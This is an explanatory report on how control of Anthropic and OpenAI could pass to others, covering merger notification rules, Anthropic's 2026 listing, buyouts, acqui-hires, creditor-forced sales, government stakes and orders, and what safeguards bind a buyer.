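American merger notification rules apply mainly to stock that carries votes. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before its holding of voting securities passes a threshold, and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the purchase. The threshold changes every year and was a little over $130 million in 2026. Stock that gives its owner no vote for directors does not count toward it, even if the stock is worth $161 billion.

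An investor can normally buy convertible stock without notifying anyone, but must notify and wait before converting it into voting shares if the voting shares it would then hold exceed the threshold. Amazon's Class N shares gain votes only when someone else holds them, so Amazon should not have to notify as long as it keeps them. The unaffiliated buyer would be acquiring voting stock, so it would have to notify before completing any of the purchases in the table above. An exception for passive investors covers stakes of up to 10%, but a buyer that meant to influence or take over the company could not use it.

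The authorities can act without a notification. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids any purchase of stock, voting or nonvoting, that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC could therefore challenge Google's nonvoting stake today. It would have to explain how such a stake reduces competition between Claude and Google's Gemini models, and its case would probably centre on the exchange of information and the computing contracts.

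A full takeover by Google would make that case much easier, because one company would then set the prices and release dates of both Claude and Gemini. A court could stop the sale even if Anthropic's founders and a majority of its board agreed to it and waived Google's 14.99% cap. Amazon and Microsoft would be obvious witnesses for the government, since both compete with Google and sell Claude.

A sovereign wealth fund or a group of private investors would face fewer of these obstacles, provided it did not already own a competing AI company. It would have no overlapping products and might welcome the existing cloud contracts. But it would need a great deal of money, and the obvious partners for raising it are the same technology companies whose participation would prompt renewed scrutiny from competition authorities.

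## How does a stock market listing test these arrangements?

Anthropic's listing let anyone buy its shares but did not give public investors enough votes to force or block a sale. OpenAI is still private and may list in 2027, so it has time to ask for looser safeguards before it does.

### Anthropic's first weeks on Nasdaq

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed publicly on 26 October, began marketing the shares at $70 to $78 each on 10 November, and set the final price at $83 on 18 November.

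The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports a final total of 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and the co-founders, who sold a small part of their holdings, received the rest. The nonvoting stock that Anthropic sold to seven technology companies brought the total to $119.5 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the offering as the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June.

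The price has moved a great deal since, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and other reports. The market values below assume about 13.3 billion outstanding shares. The $2 trillion valuation that headlines gave Anthropic on its first day also included shares that employees and others may receive later.

| Date | Share price | Approximate market value |
| --- | --- | --- |
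| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | $1.6 trillion |

### What public investors can and can't do

Before the listing, Anthropic could largely choose its stockholders. Now a hedge fund or a foreign government can buy Class A shares through a broker. An investor that passes 5% of a listed company's voting stock generally has to disclose its stake and say whether it wants to influence the company.

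An activist investor could use such a stake to campaign in public for a sale or run a proxy contest. At Anthropic, the investor would lose the vote if the founders cast their 50.1% against it. The shares sold in the offering together carry only about 7% of the general vote.

Listing also forces Anthropic to disclose more. In 2024 an outsider had to get Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware, but a company that goes public must attach its charter to the prospectus. Once listed, it must report a signed merger agreement, a change of control or a director's departure within four business days. If the trustees replaced two directors to stop a merger, investors would soon know, and the share price would probably fall because shareholders would be less likely to receive the merger premium.

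The founders will watch the share price even though a fall can't take away their votes. Each holds about 239 million shares, including options, according to figures in Financial Express, so a $10 fall would cut the value of each founder's holding by roughly $2.4 billion. They have pledged to give most of it away, which makes the loss less personal but would leave less for their charities.

A falling price can also lead to lawsuits from investors who say the company misled them. Anthropic prepared for this by warning in a draft prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. It also warned that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News. An investor who bought after reading those warnings would struggle to claim that Anthropic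 hid the risk.

### Controlled company status

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and board nominations to them. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. A controlled company's audit committee must still be independent.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which has a say over the seventh board seat.

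Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies. The deal lawyer at Legal 500 attributes the status to the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the first day. KSL and UA.News, both drawing on reports about the prospectus, attribute it to the Trust's power to elect most of the directors. The second explanation is more likely to be Anthropic's own.

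The difference will matter when the founders leave. If the status rests on the Trust, Anthropic can keep its exemptions after the Class F share ends. If it rests on the Class F share, Anthropic would have to adopt the normal rules, usually within a year. As an executive, Amodei would then have to leave the nominating committee, and independent directors would take over the founders' say on the seventh seat.

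### How investors and index providers responded

The voting rules did not keep buyers away, as investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. This is weak evidence that they liked Anthropic's governance, because no other company of its kind was listed. An analyst in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought some of the demand might reflect a fear of missing out.

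The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association whose members include large American pension funds, holds that every common share should have one vote. In 2025 it extended this policy to other arrangements that separate voting power from ownership, as CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* explains. The paper does not mention Anthropic, but Anthropic's structure clearly conflicts with the policy, since neither the Trust's share nor Founder LLC's has any economic value. The policy does not bind companies or CII's own members.

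Many large investors also follow the recommendations of proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders on how to vote at company meetings. The recommendations of the two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, for Anthropic's first annual meeting are unconfirmed. Legal 500 expects proxy advisers to ask first what happens when the founders cannot agree. In that case the Class F votes normally follow the public's, which advisers may welcome.

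Some stock indexes have been quick to add Anthropic. It joined MSCI's global indexes at the end of November, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives 21 December as its entry date for that index. Joining the S&P 500 will take at least a year because that index requires positive earnings, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. The tests in these reports concern size, profit and the number of tradable shares. From 2017 to 2023, S&P also excluded new companies with unequal voting shares.

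Index funds must hold whatever is in the index they follow, so they can't sell Anthropic's shares to protest its voting rules. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, Khaleej Times reports. That would be about 4% of all Class A stock, which could matter if the founders deadlocked and the public vote became decisive.

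### Pressure from employees and lenders

Anthropic pays its employees partly in stock. The founders can outvote any investor, but they can't make a researcher stay if a rival offers shares with better prospects. Staff can also pressure a board, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. If Anthropic's share price stayed low for a year or two, its employees might support a sale that gave them cash.

Employees can already sell some of their stock. Most earlier holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders for up to 365. But The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Another 303 million shares become available on 15 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Because employees can sell gradually on the market, they depend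 less on a takeover for their money.

The need for capital is a larger problem. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement added about $118 billion before fees, for a total of nearly $250 billion. In its 2 November filing, it disclosed about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It has money for the near future but must find roughly $645 billion more over the life of those contracts, from revenue, loans or new shares.

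Selling new shares would not dilute the founders' votes, but Anthropic would have to sell more of them to raise the same amount at a lower price. Raising $100 billion would take about 1.35 billion shares at the low of 25 November, or about 820 million at the record price eight days later.

Borrowing gives lenders influence instead. Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic hopes for an investment-grade credit rating and would like to use debt in future, according to Khaleej Times. thezvi puts Anthropic's bonds one notch below that grade. Lenders often limit what a company can do with its assets, and bondholders can often demand repayment after a change of control. Whether Anthropic's existing bonds include that right is unconfirmed. If they do, a buyer would need extra cash to pay them off.

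On balance, the listing probably makes a forced sale to a technology company less likely, because Anthropic can now ask millions of investors for money. That advantage would disappear if AI companies could no longer borrow or sell shares, as investors briefly feared in November. The founders might then accept a buyer they would have refused a month earlier.

### Could the founders take Anthropic private?

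The founders could propose a buyout themselves, perhaps with Amazon, Google or an investment fund, and keep their shares while everyone else received cash. They might want to avoid quarterly reporting and daily changes in the share price.

SEC Rule 13e-3 adds disclosure duties when the company or someone who controls it takes part in a deal that would end the listing. The buyers must disclose their reasons, the alternatives they considered, any outside valuations, and whether they believe the deal is fair to the other stockholders. Stockholders must receive this information at least 20 days before the vote or the purchase of their shares. The SEC checks the disclosure but does not decide whether the price is fair.

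Delaware law deals with fairness. Under section 144 of the General Corporation Law, which the legislature rewrote in 2025, a controlling stockholder can protect a going-private deal from legal challenge by using two safeguards together:

- A committee of disinterested directors must have the power to negotiate and to reject the deal, and must approve it or recommend it.
- The deal must depend on a vote of the disinterested stockholders, and a majority of the votes they cast must be in favour.

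Without both, the deal can still go ahead, but if stockholders sue, the buyers may have to prove that it was fair. This would be a serious risk for a company of Anthropic's size, because holders other than the founders own about 11.7 billion shares, so underpaying by $1 a share could lead to a claim for $11.7 billion.

Legal 500 describes a recent buyout with the same basic structure. In October 2026, an investment company agreed to buy Surgery Partners, a hospital operator, for $23.50 a share. Bain Capital kept its stake of about 39%, while the other stockholders were to receive cash. A special committee with its own lawyers and bankers negotiated the price, which was about 9% lower than the $25.75 a share Bain had proposed 21 months earlier, in January 2025.

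Anthropic's founders would have the same advantage of choosing when to make an offer. If they had proposed $96 a share on 25 November, 30% above that day's low, their offer would have been 21% below the market price eight days later. A committee that accepted quickly would have cost the other holders about $300 billion, though nobody could have known that at the time.

The founders and the Trust could together approve a buyout, like any other merger, without public shareholders' votes. A judge might then treat the Trust and the founders as one controlling group. The Trust's directors would not be disqualified from the committee just because the Trust had elected them, but a court would ask whether they had bargained independently. The Amodeis, as buyers, could not rely on the safe harbour that protects a PBC's disinterested directors.

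Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell would be obvious candidates for the committee. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund Hastings set up was interested in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic stock in the offering. If the fund bought stock, Hastings would have some reason to want a high price, as the public holders would.

The trustees have no financial stake, so they would not profit from a low offer. They might support a buyout if they thought pressure from the stock market was leading Anthropic to release models too soon, especially if the Class T share stayed in place afterward. But they have no money to contribute, and the founders have far too little. At the 3 December price, buying out everyone else would cost about $1.4 trillion, or about $740 billion if all the Class N holders kept their shares. The founders could approve a buyout much more easily than they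 could fund one, and whoever supplied the money would probably ask for some control in return.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI confidentially sent the SEC a prospectus in June 2026 but has not filed it publicly. In November, Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was not planning to go public before 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes it would be ready by then, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

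Private investment has allowed OpenAI to delay listing. Nairametrics reported on 7 November that the company had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to Reuters' sources. As long as it can raise money privately, it has little need to accept terms it dislikes in order to list.

Listing OpenAI would not by itself be a change of control, because the Foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N stock. For the same reason, OpenAI would presumably qualify as a controlled company. Its commitments to the two states about independent directors would still apply, even where the exchange's rules did not.

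Some steps in a listing would need the Foundation's approval, and a few would also require notice to the attorneys general. The table shows how the California agreement applies to the usual steps.

| Step | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to the states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing a prospectus | Not needed for the filing itself | No |
| Selling shares with no vote on directors | Probably not needed | No |
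| Selling shares that vote on directors | Probably needed, because the Class B exception covers acquisitions | Only if control changes or the Class N rights shrink materially |
| Amending the governance guidelines to suit the exchange | Needed | No |
| Adopting a new charter that leaves the mission and Class N rights alone | Probably not needed | No |
| Giving executives a controlling share like Anthropic's Class F | Needed | Yes |
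| Changing the mission | Needed | Yes |
| Selling some of the Foundation's ordinary shares | The Foundation decides | No |

### Could OpenAI change the agreements first?

Fortune predicted in June 2026 that OpenAI might ask to change its 2025 agreements with California and Delaware. Advocates have asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after a listing.

OpenAI would have good reasons to seek changes before it lists. Nasdaq forbids listed companies from disproportionately reducing the voting rights of their existing public stockholders, and the New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule. Stockholders may also sue. Legal 500 notes that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, ended up in Delaware's Court of Chancery after trying to add founder control seven years after going public. Anthropic avoided that problem by creating its Class F share before selling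 any stock to the public.

The advocates' request is also relevant because start-up charters usually convert investors' preferred stock into ordinary shares when the company goes public, which ends the investors' special rights. The California agreement gives the Foundation its rights for as long as it holds Class N stock and mentions no such conversion. A clear statement from OpenAI would still help, because lawyers normally rewrite the whole charter for a listing.

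OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent, as well as any agreement needed from the states, to weaken the Foundation's powers. Even if both attorneys general released OpenAI from its commitments, the Class N rights would remain in the charter until the Foundation agreed to give them up. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they might agree if they thought the listing depended on it.

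It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to renegotiate with California. Paragraphs 2 and 7 of the agreement give the Foundation its powers, which suggests that OpenAI can't remove those powers without the state's written consent. But paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a charter amendment that would end them. OpenAI could argue that the notice clause would be pointless if such an amendment were already forbidden. California could answer that the clause gives it time to object and does not permit a breach.

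A request tied to a 2027 listing could go to Bonta's and Jennings's successors. They would have to weigh the benefit of new capital for OpenAI against giving up powers that would be very hard to restore once the public owned shares.

The public might have little time to comment on OpenAI's new charter. A company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares to investors. Anthropic waited exactly 15 days, and its shares were trading nine days later. On the same timetable, advocates would have just over three weeks between seeing OpenAI's charter and the first day of trading. The attorneys general could ask for a draft much earlier, at one of their regular meetings with OpenAI.

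## Can control pass without a merger or a share purchase?

A rival, a lender or a government could gain much of the practical power over OpenAI or Anthropic without merging with it or buying its shares. The special stock and consent rights mainly cover mergers, new voting shares and sales of assets, and they offer much less protection when staff leave, a bankruptcy judge takes charge or a federal official gives an order. OpenAI has also promised to help a rival in certain circumstances, which could transfer power in a way its mission allows.

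### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, an AI start-up, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. According to press reports, it also paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft bought no shares, and Inflection kept its board, charter and models. Inflection was also a PBC, but that status did not prevent the deal.

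Google did something similar in July 2025 with Windsurf, a maker of coding software that OpenAI had planned to buy for about $3 billion. When OpenAI's deal collapsed, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, but took no stake in the company. Within days, another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf.

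The company's board has to agree to the licence, but it can't stop the hiring. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen trade secrets, so the hiring firm has a reason to pay for a licence and a promise not to sue.

Most of OpenAI's staff nearly moved to Microsoft in November 2023. On 20 November, three days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft announced that he and Greg Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people.

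If the employees had resigned, the nonprofit would have kept complete legal control of a company with almost no staff. The directors gave in to the threat, although nobody knows how many employees would have left. The employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so they had money to lose if OpenAI collapsed, and signing a letter was much easier than resigning.

A rival would now find it harder to hire a whole company. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi. But the rival might need only a few hundred of the most important researchers. At Anthropic, it could also weaken the voting structure by hiring founders. If five of the seven left and lost their places in Founder LLC, the process that ends the Class F share would begin.

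### Is a non-exclusive licence a sale of material assets?

A non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models would probably not count as a sale that the Foundation could block. A seller normally gives up what it sells, whereas OpenAI would still own its models and could license them to someone else. OpenAI has also licensed its technology to Microsoft on broad terms for years, so it would be awkward to call the next such licence a sale. The Foundation can also block a Deemed Liquidation Event, but the only licences that term usually includes are exclusive ones.

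The Foundation would have a better argument if the licence were permanent, covered every model, and allowed the other company to modify and resell them, and if OpenAI's leading researchers left as part of the deal. A judge might then decide that the whole package amounted to a sale. A price close to the value of the entire business would also help the Foundation's case.

The Safety and Security Committee's approval right may apply more clearly. Giving another company copies of OpenAI's models affects who can misuse or steal them, so it looks like a security decision, and OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when making those decisions. The attorneys general probably wouldn't get the 21-day notice, because OpenAI's directors and stockholders would stay the same.

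Anthropic's board would decide whether to grant the licence, and the Trust's directors could vote against it. The founders would not get to vote on it as stockholders. Anthropic previously had to notify the Trust before transferring a capable model. If that duty survived the listing, it might apply to a licence that included a copy of such a model.

Competition authorities can review some deals that these safeguards don't cover. The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger under British law. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. A deal that took the core of OpenAI or Anthropic would be much harder to clear on that ground.

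### How creditors can force a sale

A borrower that misses a payment or breaks another important term of a loan is in default, and the lender can then usually demand the whole debt at once. If the borrower pledged assets as security, the lender can also seize and sell them. Under Delaware's section 272, many such transfers do not need a stockholder vote.

Lenders and suppliers without security can sue, or push the company into bankruptcy. The company's board can file for bankruptcy itself. Three creditors with undisputed claims can also file against a company that is generally failing to pay its debts. A case under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code can then change control in two ways:

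- The company sells its assets with the judge's permission, normally after an auction, and creditors receive the proceeds.
- The judge confirms a reorganisation plan, which can cancel the existing shares and give new ones to the creditors.

In bankruptcy, stockholders are paid last, and a judge can confirm a reorganization plan over their objection if it meets the legal tests. Under section 303 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the company can carry out a confirmed plan without a further vote by its directors or stockholders. A plan could therefore cancel OpenAI's Class N stock, or Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares. Creditors who wanted to recreate the old structure would have trouble doing so, because when a company issues stock under a plan, the Bankruptcy Code requires its new charter to ban nonvoting shares and distribute votes appropriately among the classes.

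The Foundation could try to use its consent right to block an auction, but a bankruptcy judge might not respect it. Courts have disagreed about vetoes over the bankruptcy filing itself. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce one that a lender held through a single share of Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company. Two years later, a federal appeals court upheld a genuine investor's veto in a case about a car rental business. The Foundation looks more like that investor because it has a large, real investment, but its six consent rights do not mention bankruptcy. California's notice clause would not help much, because it applies when the Foundation consents to a change of control, and a court could order one without that consent.

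### What each company owes

Anthropic had little conventional debt before its listing. Bloomberg and Reuters reported $6.2 billion of notes owed to Amazon at the end of June and a $15 billion bank credit line arranged in September (*Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, The Business Times, 2026). Separate companies have also borrowed to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for a data centre in Ohio, which it will lease for 20 years, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia backing $105 billion in financing for OpenAI data center in Ohio* (2026).

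| Obligation | Amount | What the other side could take after a default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's notes to Amazon | $6.2 billion | Cash, or nonvoting shares if Amazon converts |
| Anthropic's bank credit line | Up to $15 billion | The collateral, once Anthropic has borrowed |
| Chips leased to Anthropic, first deal | $35 billion | The chips, and a claim for unpaid rent |
| Chips leased to Anthropic, second deal | $63 billion | The chips, and a claim for unpaid rent |
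| OpenAI's Ohio data centre | Up to $105 billion | The data centre, and a claim for unpaid rent |

Anthropic's bank credit line is the most direct route to a forced sale because it is secured by collateral. It is unconfirmed whether that collateral includes Anthropic's models. The banks must release the collateral if two of the three main rating agencies give Anthropic an investment-grade rating. *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that bond investors expect a rating one or two notches below investment grade.

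Amazon's notes are less dangerous. Amazon can convert them into shares worth many times the debt, so it has no reason to demand cash while Anthropic's share price is anywhere near its current level. The chip lenders have a claim on the chips. capefearadvisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of the first $35 billion. If the lenders seized the chips, Anthropic would still own Claude but might not have enough hardware to run it.

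Anthropic's fixed computing commitments are far larger than its loans. Roughly $70 billion is due within a year, which is close to a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. Hindustan Times puts the total through 2030 at $447.5 billion, which leaves an average of roughly $120 billion a year after the first year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, and that it warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

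Anthropic raised more than $100 billion at its listing, enough to cover the first year's payments even if revenue fell sharply. The risk would come later, if growth stopped and investors would no longer lend. A low credit rating would make borrowing harder, because the US market for investment-grade corporate bonds is about five times the size of the junk bond market, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

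OpenAI is private, so outsiders know less about its debts. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. That is still a lot of money, but a company with a 20-year lease needs investors to be willing to keep funding it for a long time.

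Suppliers would often do better to renegotiate than to force a sale. A bankrupt company can cancel leases, and the Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim for lost rent on land or buildings. On a lease with 20 years left, the limit is about three years' rent. Amazon and Google would also lose most or all of the value of their Anthropic shares if creditors took the company. They might accept later payment in exchange for contract terms that give them more influence, and no safeguard would cover such a deal.

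A stockholder's lender can also end up with shares. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that SoftBank wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake and had also offered banks a corporate guarantee. If SoftBank defaulted, the banks might take OpenAI stock, but they could not use it to choose a director.

### A stake for the US government

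OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. A 5% stake was worth nearly $43 billion in July 2026, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, and $62.5 billion at the November valuation. Altman wants other American AI companies to give the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory version, a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares.

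| Proposal or earlier deal | Government's stake | Power over the company | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | Undisclosed | Preliminary talks |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes and board seats | Announced June 2026 |
| Intel | 9.9%, for $8.9 billion | No board seat | Agreed August 2025 |
| US Steel | A "golden share" without equity | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Agreed 2025 |

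Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described OpenAI's talks with the administration as very preliminary, and SAN thought the fund would probably need an act of Congress. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that President Trump told TIME around the start of October that he "might" take stakes in both companies. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* and a Reuters summary of it reported that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration in June, and a source told Reuters the same in July. No completed deal with either company is on record.

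Nobody has disclosed whether the government's shares in OpenAI would carry voting rights. Even if they did, a 5% stake would not let the government appoint a director, because only the Foundation can do that. The Foundation would probably have to approve any new shares with the right to vote on directors. If OpenAI Group issued the full 5% as new stock, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22.3% to 21.2%, and the attorneys general could ask why a charity should accept that loss.

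If Anthropic issued new Class A shares equal to 5% of the company, they would carry about 4% of the general vote. Shares equal to half the company would carry about 32%, still less than the founders' 50.1%. But The Next Web reports that Sanders wants the government to use its shares to get board seats and block harmful decisions. Congress could override the companies' charters to make that possible, though The Next Web says the bill is widely considered unlikely to pass.

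A golden share like US Steel's would give the government more power than a 5% stake, letting it block a decision without owning anything. OpenAI would probably need the Foundation's approval to create one that limited the Foundation's rights. Axios raises the concern that an ordinary stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to restrict the company's models.

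### Orders instead of shares

The government can influence what a company makes without owning any of it. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said the Department of Defense had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The department wanted the company to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It is untested whether this power includes ordering a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions, or to retrain one. Anthropic could argue that the government may demand priority for an existing product but not a different product. The government could answer that the restrictions are only contract terms.

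The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some military uses, according to a Greek news report that relays Politico. The label puts pressure on a company by cutting it off from government business. A court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a software vendor's page that cites court records. The Commerce Department had separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and lifted the limits in late June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

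None of these measures needs approval from the Foundation, the Trust or stockholders. Replacing directors would not help, because the new ones would also have to obey a valid order. The company's main defence is to challenge the order in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president who wanted to run an AI company would therefore need a clear legal basis.

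### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing and offer its help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise is meant to prevent a race in the late stages of development that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

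Not For Private Gain notes that the agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. That makes the promise harder to dismiss as an old blog post. But OpenAI still decides which projects are close enough and safe enough, and the Charter gives a rival no right to demand help.

Suppose OpenAI's directors estimate in 2028 that Anthropic has a 60% chance of building such a system within two years. They also trust its safety work. They could do several things, with different consequences for control:

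- OpenAI could stop training new models. The Foundation would keep control, and no sale would have taken place.
- It could lend researchers and computing power, or license its models without exclusivity. Most of the power would pass to Anthropic, probably without triggering the Foundation's right over sales.
- It could transfer its models outright or merge. The Foundation would have to approve, and a merger that changed control would also require 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

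A state would find it hard to prove that the directors had betrayed the mission by doing something the Charter describes. Investors might sue, but the directors could call the move a safety decision, and in safety decisions they must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The strongest objection would be to the directors' judgment of the rival. A board that wanted to sell for other reasons could use the Charter's promise to justify its choice.

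Competition law is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI may lawfully stop competing on its own, but an agreement between two leading rivals that one will stop is normally illegal, whatever the motive. A merger would face the usual reviews. OpenAI's present finances also make the promise hard to keep, because it would still owe rent on its data centres after it stopped selling new models. It could sublet them to the rival, which would count as assistance and help pay its creditors.

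It is unclear whether OpenAI still intends to keep the promise. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it does and to describe any preparations it has made.

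## Would any of these safeguards bind a buyer?

A buyer would inherit OpenAI's or Anthropic's contracts, but it could normally replace the charter and cancel the special stock that most of the safeguards depend on. OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware would probably stay with the Foundation. A safeguard would usually remain in force after a sale only if the seller made it part of the deal.

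### What passes to the buyer

Suppose everyone with a right to approve the sale has done so, and the sale has closed. In a merger, section 259 of the General Corporation Law transfers everything the disappearing company had to the surviving corporation, including its property, contracts, debts and duties. Creditors can enforce the debts as if the surviving corporation had incurred them. Pending lawsuits continue under section 261.

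The charter does not carry over in the same way, because the merger agreement determines the surviving corporation's charter. The duties that section 259 passes on probably do not include a public benefit purpose. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to swap PBC shares for shares in an ordinary corporation, which would have been unnecessary if the purpose survived automatically.

The form of the deal determines who ends up bound:

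- In a direct merger, the target merges into the buyer and disappears. The buyer's own charter governs, and the buyer itself becomes a party to the target's contracts.
- In a subsidiary merger, the target combines with a company that the buyer owns, and either of the two can survive. The contracts bind the survivor but not its parent.
- In an asset sale, the buyer takes the models, code and equipment it wants, along with only the contracts and debts it agrees to accept. The seller keeps its charter, its special stock and the money. (Courts make exceptions, for example when a sale is a merger in disguise or a fraud on creditors.)

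Most buyers would choose the subsidiary merger. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion for computing, and a buyer would rather have a subsidiary owe that money than owe it directly. This structure also weakens any safety promise in the target's contracts. If the target had agreed not to release models without outside approval, its new parent could move the researchers to another subsidiary and release the next model from there, unless the contract also covered affiliates.

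A contract may also bar either side from assigning it without the other's consent. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a merger in which the target company survives is not an assignment, because the same company still holds the contract. A federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a software licence in 1991. If a safety contract has a clause ending it on a change of control, it would end when the sale closes, whether or not the merger counts as an assignment.

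The table shows what happens by default, if nobody negotiates anything different.

| Legal form | Direct merger | Subsidiary merger | Asset sale | Who could waive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter terms, such as the public benefit purpose | End, unless the buyer's charter has them | Last only if the new charter keeps them | Stay with the seller | The board and stockholders; at OpenAI, also the Foundation |
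| Special stock: OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T | Ends | Ends, unless the merger agreement leaves it in place | Stays with the seller | The Foundation; the Trust, or possibly Anthropic's founders and employees |
| Contracts, such as the safety committee's approval right | Bind the buyer, unless their terms end them | Bind the subsidiary, unless their terms end them | Bind the buyer only if it accepts them | The parties to each contract |
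| Undertakings to California and Delaware | Bind the Foundation, probably not the buyer | Bind the Foundation, probably not the buyer | Bind the Foundation, probably not the buyer | The Foundation and the state together |

A direct merger into another PBC would be less destructive. If OpenAI Group merged into Anthropic, for example, OpenAI's business would come under Anthropic's benefit purpose and a board on which the Trust elects most directors.

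After an asset sale, the company would still have its mission and a great deal of cash, but it would no longer have its models. It could hire researchers and start again, but the buyer would probably demand a promise not to compete. California generally refuses to enforce such promises against employees, but it does enforce them against the seller of a business.

### A benefit purpose with one stockholder

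A buyer might leave the public benefit purpose in the charter, perhaps to reassure employees. The directors would still have to balance the same interests, but only stockholders can enforce that duty, and the buyer would be the only stockholder. The buyer could also replace the directors or delete the purpose at any time.

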